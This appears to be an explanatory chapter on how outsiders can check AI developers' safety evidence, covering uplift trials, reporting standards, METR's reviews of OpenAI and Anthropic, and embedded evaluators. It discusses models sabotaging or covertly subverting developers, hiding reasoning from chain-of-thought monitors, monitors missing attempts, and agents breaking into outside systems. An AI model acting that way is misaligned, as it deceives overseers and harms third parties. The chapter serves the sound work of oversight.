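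But all these calculations take the counts as given. If two of the five people who finished in the internet-only group had secretly used a chatbot every evening, the table would still show 5 of 76 and the test would still give 0.759. If recruiters had admitted people with years of laboratory practice, random assignment would have spread them across both groups and the arithmetic would look just as sound, but the trial would have measured what AI does for experienced people. Raw data would help a little, because the checker could see whether the nine finishers had reported more biology experience than the others. If they had lied on the form, only outside evidence, such as a university transcript, would show it.

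### When a cheaper test points the same way

A checker who can't repeat a trial may be able to rerun a related test, such as a public set of questions about laboratory problems. How much this adds depends on how the two tests are related, and a low score is usually more informative than a high one. Suppose 95% of models that would help beginners in a laboratory score above expert level on the questions, and 60% of models that wouldn't help also do. These figures are invented, but many models now beat experts on biology questions. If the checker starts out undecided, a high score raises the probability that the model would help beginners from 50% to only 61%, while a low score reduces it to 11%.

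This reasoning assumes that a model can't help people in the laboratory without doing well on the questions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a stand-in test can rule out a danger only if a model can't do the dangerous task without succeeding on the test. They think developers may be able to justify that assumption for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting alone, which might find a route that nobody tested. They want developers to publish and justify their assumptions, where that is safe, and outside experts to review them.

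Two estimates from biology also clearly disagree. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.4, with an upper limit of 2.62. The intervals don't overlap, but the gap between them is only 0.01.

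Both results can be right, because one study measured correct answers on a screen and the other measured work at a bench. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that text is a poor way to teach handling skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some of the models' ability was also lost on screen, where Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the beginners using them. A checker who took high benchmark scores, or even the on-screen trial, as confirmation of large laboratory uplift would have expected far more than Hong and colleagues found.

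Cheaper tests are more useful for checking a single step. For example, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial often made mistakes when choosing sequences and reagents for DNA assembly. This step is computer work, so a checker can give a newer model the same kind of problem as an agentic task and run it many times. If the newer model gets it right, the 2025 result for that task probably no longer applies, though participants would still have to carry out the assembly.

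Agreement between two tests adds little if both have the same fault. If the developer's trial and the checker's question set both used a model that refused dangerous requests, both would understate its ability. A matching result also supports the developer's conclusion about the model, but doesn't show that the developer ran the trial as described.

### What the developer has to report

A checker can't start most of this work without a detailed report. STREAM v1, the standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria in six groups, from the threat a test addresses to how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point if it gives only the stated minimum. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies all 28.

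The criteria apply to chemical and biological benchmarks. For uplift trials, which are harder to standardise, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run them and offer provisional recommendations. The table shows which records would support the checks above.

| Check | What the report should contain | Source in STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the plan with the result | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered it | Benchmark criteria |
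| Identify the model | The exact version, its active safeguards and how testers got the best performance from it | Benchmark criteria |
| Grade again | The graders' qualifications, their instructions, whether they were blind and how far they agreed | Benchmark criteria |
| Judge the recruitment | What counted as a "novice", how the developer found participants, and their background | Uplift recommendations |
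| Look for cheating | How the developer monitored the comparison group, and any notable breaches | Uplift recommendations |
| Judge the help people received | AI training, earlier AI experience, the models available and any extra tools | Uplift recommendations |
| Interpret a null result | What the sample was large enough to show | Uplift recommendations |

Neither STREAM's 28 criteria nor the recommendations call for participant-level data, retained samples or a list of all trials started. McCaslin and colleagues also say that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could describe a badly designed trial perfectly.

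*Principles and Guidelines*, which does cover uplift trials, goes further. At its first level, researchers disclose whether they followed each practice, such as registration. At the second, they share the materials themselves, including data and code. At the third, an independent party confirms that the registration predates the data and that the code produces the reported results. The fourth level covers re-analysis with the same methods, re-analysis with other reasonable methods, and new trials. According to the guidelines, a result can pass one of these three tests and fail another. Hong and colleagues' trial meets much of the second level, since anyone can download the plans and the code. The paper's data section doesn't show whether an outsider could complete the third-level checks.

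### Keeping hazardous details secret

Some of what a checker needs would also help an attacker. To judge whether a task is a good stand-in for making a pathogen, an expert has to see the task, the scoring guide and probably some of the answers. If the developer publishes these, attackers may learn the skill being tested.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by choosing harmless tasks. Hong and colleagues used a virus that doesn't cause disease, along with laboratory bacteria and human cells free of known pathogens, so they could publish their success thresholds in full. McCaslin and colleagues caution that a harmless agent may not perfectly mimic the dangerous one. This approach also doesn't suit a trial in which people write attack plans, because the plans themselves are dangerous.

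McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave details that have to stay secret out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. An expert in Paskov and colleagues' study proposed advisory boards of specialists to judge what is safe to release, along with different levels of access for different readers. Hong and colleagues had such a board, on which experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and approved it. Two of the trial's funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, each had a representative on the board, so a developer who copies the arrangement should consider who the members are.

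The developer could write a full annex for cleared reviewers and a public version with the dangerous passages blacked out. If it also publishes a cryptographic hash of the full annex, a later reviewer can confirm that they are reading the same document the first reviewer read. The public version should include everything that isn't hazardous. Group sizes, drop-out numbers, recruitment methods, grader agreement, dates and departures from the protocol don't help anyone make a weapon, so a developer who cites biosecurity for withholding them should have to explain why.

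Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts said contracts can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but whether outside researchers can get such terms depends on how much they rely on the developer. A developer's lawyers may also object to sharing chat logs that reveal how an unreleased model behaves, but a reviewer can usually read them after signing a confidentiality agreement.

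Reviewers' statements have to be specific, because the public can't see the review itself. "Independent experts reviewed our methodology" could mean a week with the raw data or an hour with a slide presentation. Reviewers should state which files they opened, whether they recalculated the main result from participant-level data, whether they regraded any work, what they asked for and didn't get, and where they disagreed with the developer.

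## Relying on outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

Most people who read about the invented developer's volunteer trial or its two weeks of red-teaming will never see the chat logs, time sheets or raw marks, so they have to rely on someone who has. That may be a reviewer who reads the developer's documents over a few weeks, or an embedded evaluator who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Both can find mistakes that other outsiders would miss. How much their opinion is worth depends on what the developer lets them see and publish.

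### Why developers bring in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum gives third-party assessment three purposes. For confirmation, outsiders examine the developer's own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. For robustness, they test the same safety conclusion with their own methods, which can include trying to break the safeguards. For supplementation, they do part of the developer's work because it lacks the staff or expertise. If the invented developer had hired virologists to write its 500 biology questions, that would be supplementation, and naming them in the system card wouldn't mean that anyone had checked the 71%.

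The Forum describes two ways to confirm a result without rerunning the tests. A methodology reviewer examines whether a test measures what it is supposed to, what it leaves out, and whether the scoring and statistics are sound. For example, a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking real systems. A holistic reviewer follows the whole argument from the test results to the developer's decision.

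Methodology reviewers can't catch errors that appear only when the tests run, such as a grader that never starts. Holistic reviewers work from documents that describe how the safeguards should operate, and the real safeguards may behave differently.

The Forum considers methodology reviews most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design. A reviewer who saw the plan for the volunteer trial before recruitment could ask for more than 80 people, or for graders who don't know which group wrote each plan. After the trial, the reviewer could only point out what was missing.

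### The review of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and train further. An attacker could therefore train away its refusals and teach it dangerous skills. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI did this harmful training itself, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. OpenAI then tested whether the model reached "High", a danger threshold in the company's safety rules, for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks.

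In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company explains why it asked outsiders to review this work instead of repeating it. The experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, describes the process:

1. OpenAI set the scope. Recommendations had to concern better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, or additional tests. They also had to bear on catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days.
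2. OpenAI shared a draft paper on its method, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The early results and transcripts came from o4-mini, an existing OpenAI model.
3. The reviewers met OpenAI's researchers to clear up questions.
4. METR submitted 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent.
5. OpenAI ran the fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b, told the reviewers which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.
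6. METR read the published paper and judged how far OpenAI had followed the urgent recommendations.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA among four biology tests, so a new model's score on it might decide whether the model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR also wanted the harmful training to include material more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into protocols, which it then added to the training.

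METR's count of what OpenAI adopted looks like this:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI's own count was 9. The difference may come from one urgent recommendation that METR classed as only partly addressed. The total matters less than which recommendations OpenAI adopted. It implemented five of the six urgent ones in full, but only two of the six additional tests that METR proposed.

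OpenAI partly addressed METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It first replied that it used a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge how OpenAI measured the model's abilities, but couldn't tell what result would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

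OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model fell short of High even after the adversarial training. METR's review doesn't independently confirm that, because METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing it, and it stayed within OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker's resources. METR notes that those assumptions excluded, for example, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. The review does support the claim that OpenAI improved its tests and dealt with most of the problems METR thought urgent.

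METR's contract also required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote and said its conclusions hadn't changed.

### Reviewing a whole risk report

METR has gone further with Anthropic, whose risk reports set out why the company believes its models are safe enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Both models were already on sale, so the review couldn't affect their release.

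The review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report, an internal team's critique of it, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. METR rated 16 claims on the quality of the reasoning and on whether it agreed with them. It also rated nearly all of them on the adequacy of the information. It agreed with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new.

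One claim METR mostly but not fully accepted was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Developers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for bad intentions. METR argued that a model might pursue a harmful goal by habit without ever writing it down, especially if training had penalised it for writing such things. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because its abilities were limited.

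#### Asking the developer to confirm its assumptions

METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions the review's reasoning depended on. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model in any way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and whether METR had all the information a researcher would consider essential. METR couldn't publish the answers.

The checklist led to the review's most useful correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first answer, it would have endorsed a weaker argument.

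METR tried to verify the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed only one interview before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistency. This is weak evidence, because if one in five employees with relevant knowledge knew of a problem, a single interview would have an 80% chance of missing it, and ten interviews would still have about an 11% chance. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models.

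#### Judging what the public can't read

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to withhold. METR compared the full and public versions and found that the redactions were small and that the public version marked each one in place. It judged Anthropic's reasons for them (preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets) to be fair. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the withheld information that mattered to METR's conclusions, which Anthropic did. Readers can't see the withheld evidence, but they know where it is missing and that one outside reviewer thinks the omissions are reasonable.

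METR has since published four more of these reviews, in March, May, October and November 2026. They cover sabotage, misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and the risks of automating AI research. None covers the chemical and biological section, where a reader would expect evidence from uplift trials.

A review applies to one version of a document. Because Anthropic was still revising its Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, with an appendix on how they differed. The evidence also varies between reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, draws on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

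### A scale for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an outside review was. The scale runs from level 1, a time-limited audit of a system, to level 4, continuous checking designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

METR's 2025 review would probably sit towards the lower end. It had deep access to documents, but it lasted only ten weeks and depended on Anthropic answering honestly. A high level wouldn't guarantee a good audit, because quality also depends on the auditor's expertise and independence, which AVERI treats separately.

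### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can look for evidence that the developer didn't think to hand over, or didn't want to. For example, if the developer published only the best of several runs, an evaluator with access to its internal records could find the others.

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work this way. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the work will include red-teaming, safeguard testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic said at the time that the details were "still being worked out".

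#### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when they really matter (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The METR team can't share its work with METR colleagues outside the group, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

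Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. According to the company's post, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they cover. METR has said its report will describe its scope, access and limitations.

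Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

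#### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI piloted embedding before announcing a programme. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

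On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their work:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and separately assess its monitoring.
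- Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some findings.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check models' behaviour after training.

Their access depends on what OpenAI agrees each project needs, and can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

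The main complaints are about limited access to informal information. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

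An employee who knows that a test went wrong may mention it over lunch but not in a meeting the company has arranged. Under these rules, an evaluator is less likely to hear about it.

### Testing stated claims

Apollo's project has the clearest design of those announced. Six people will work for four months, and they start from four claims that the evidence could support or contradict:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
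2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming don't bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. Monitors or people could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Fixing the claims in advance has some of the benefits of registering a clinical trial. Readers will notice if the report doesn't address one of the claims, so Apollo can't quietly drop one that turns out badly. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

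Evidence can settle some of these claims more easily than others. One confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, but finding none supports it only to the extent that the monitors would have caught an attempt. If models made three attempts and the monitors caught half of all attempts, they would miss all three about 12% of the time. If they caught only one attempt in ten, that would rise to about 73%. The third claim therefore depends partly on the fourth, which is open to METR's objection that a model might act on a harmful goal without writing down its reasoning.

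Apollo can test the monitors directly by running them on a model deliberately trained to misbehave and counting how much of the misbehaviour they catch. METR recommended a similar test to Anthropic in 2025. As with expert red-teaming, the result is an upper estimate of how much real misbehaviour the monitors would catch if the planted behaviour is easier to spot.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

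Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the monitoring records show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers about the monitor. These terms are still better than those of the summer pilot, when the researchers couldn't disclose redactions.

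### Uplift trials and red-teaming

None of these arrangements would help much with the hypothetical developer's volunteer trial, because most of them concern what models might do on their own.

| Arrangement | Uplift trials | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None announced | METR has previously attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems |
| SecureBio with Anthropic | Possibly, through the chemical and biological chapter | None announced |
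| Accenture at Anthropic | None announced | Yes, including tests of safeguards |
| Apollo at OpenAI | None announced | For subversion by the model, not misuse by people |
| METR at OpenAI | None announced | Assessment of monitoring, after an earlier stress test |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | None announced | None announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None announced | None announced |

Accenture's red-teaming would be new testing, so it wouldn't necessarily confirm a search that Anthropic's specialists had already made. SecureBio comes closest to reviewing uplift evidence, but a written chapter may not show how many trials Anthropic started, how it recruited participants or whether the comparison group secretly used AI.

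OpenAI also uses outside experts in a way that readers could confuse with an uplift trial. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it asked specialists to try their own biology scenarios on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, then score how much its guidance would help experts like themselves compared with less experienced people. No beginners took part, so the results for beginners are expert opinion. Such opinions can be badly wrong, as the virologists' forecasts for Active Site's laboratory trial were.

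An embedded team could still check how the invented trial and the red-teaming were conducted if the developer added both to the team's scope, because the team could attend sessions and open the internal records itself. The team would need people who know how to run experiments with human participants, as well as people who understand AI agents.

### How far to trust a review

Nobody can rerun a reviewer's judgement, because another expert might weigh the same file differently and the first reviewer can't forget having read it. But a developer can give the file to several reviewers and have each write a conclusion before they discuss it. If each has a 40% chance of missing a particular flaw, independently of the others, two will both miss it 16% of the time, and three will all miss it about 6% of the time.

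Those figures assume that the reviewers fail for unrelated reasons. If Anthropic had stuck to its first answer about training pressure, every reviewer who relied on that answer could have made the same mistake. Having several reviewers helps most when some of them collect evidence differently, such as by interviewing staff or reading the logs. The four organisations working with OpenAI mostly study different things, so they will provide few second opinions. However, Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed.

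A developer could also test its reviewers by planting an error in a copy of a report and seeing who finds it, much as red teams can practise on a model with a known weakness. Reviewers would have to agree to this beforehand, and a planted arithmetic mistake would be a poor measure of their ability to spot a missing assumption.

#### When the developer sets the terms

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't switch regulators because it dislikes the findings, but AI developers choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may see.

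Testing time is one of the terms evaluators negotiate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced its scope to fit and disclosed all this, so readers can take into account that the test was rushed.

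Publication rights are negotiable too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, ten days before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserves the right to approve reports only when the evaluators are new to the work. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over full reports and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

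The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 were stricter. Evaluators needed written approval before publishing anything, and they had to keep the contract terms and the outputs of unreleased models confidential. A checker should therefore ask for the terms that applied to a particular review, since they may differ from what the company now promises.

Funding can also put pressure on evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, while METR says it takes no funding from AI companies.

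#### When the evidence stays private

A company can influence a report without changing its findings. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian account of Reuters' reporting, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main findings stood. Readers can't judge how much the changes mattered because they have only the final version.

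Published reasoning helps most when a disagreement doesn't depend on secret evidence. Anthropic cited Opus 4's weakness to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that being easy to hijack has little to do with ability. Outside readers can judge that argument for themselves, but they can't check the estimates of training compute, which METR says it couldn't verify either.

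If a reviewer lists each claim, the evidence for it and whether that evidence is public, readers can trust some parts of the review more than others. METR came close to this in its 2025 review by rating the claims separately and trying to mark where its conclusions depend on private information. A later reviewer with access to that information could start there instead of repeating the whole review.
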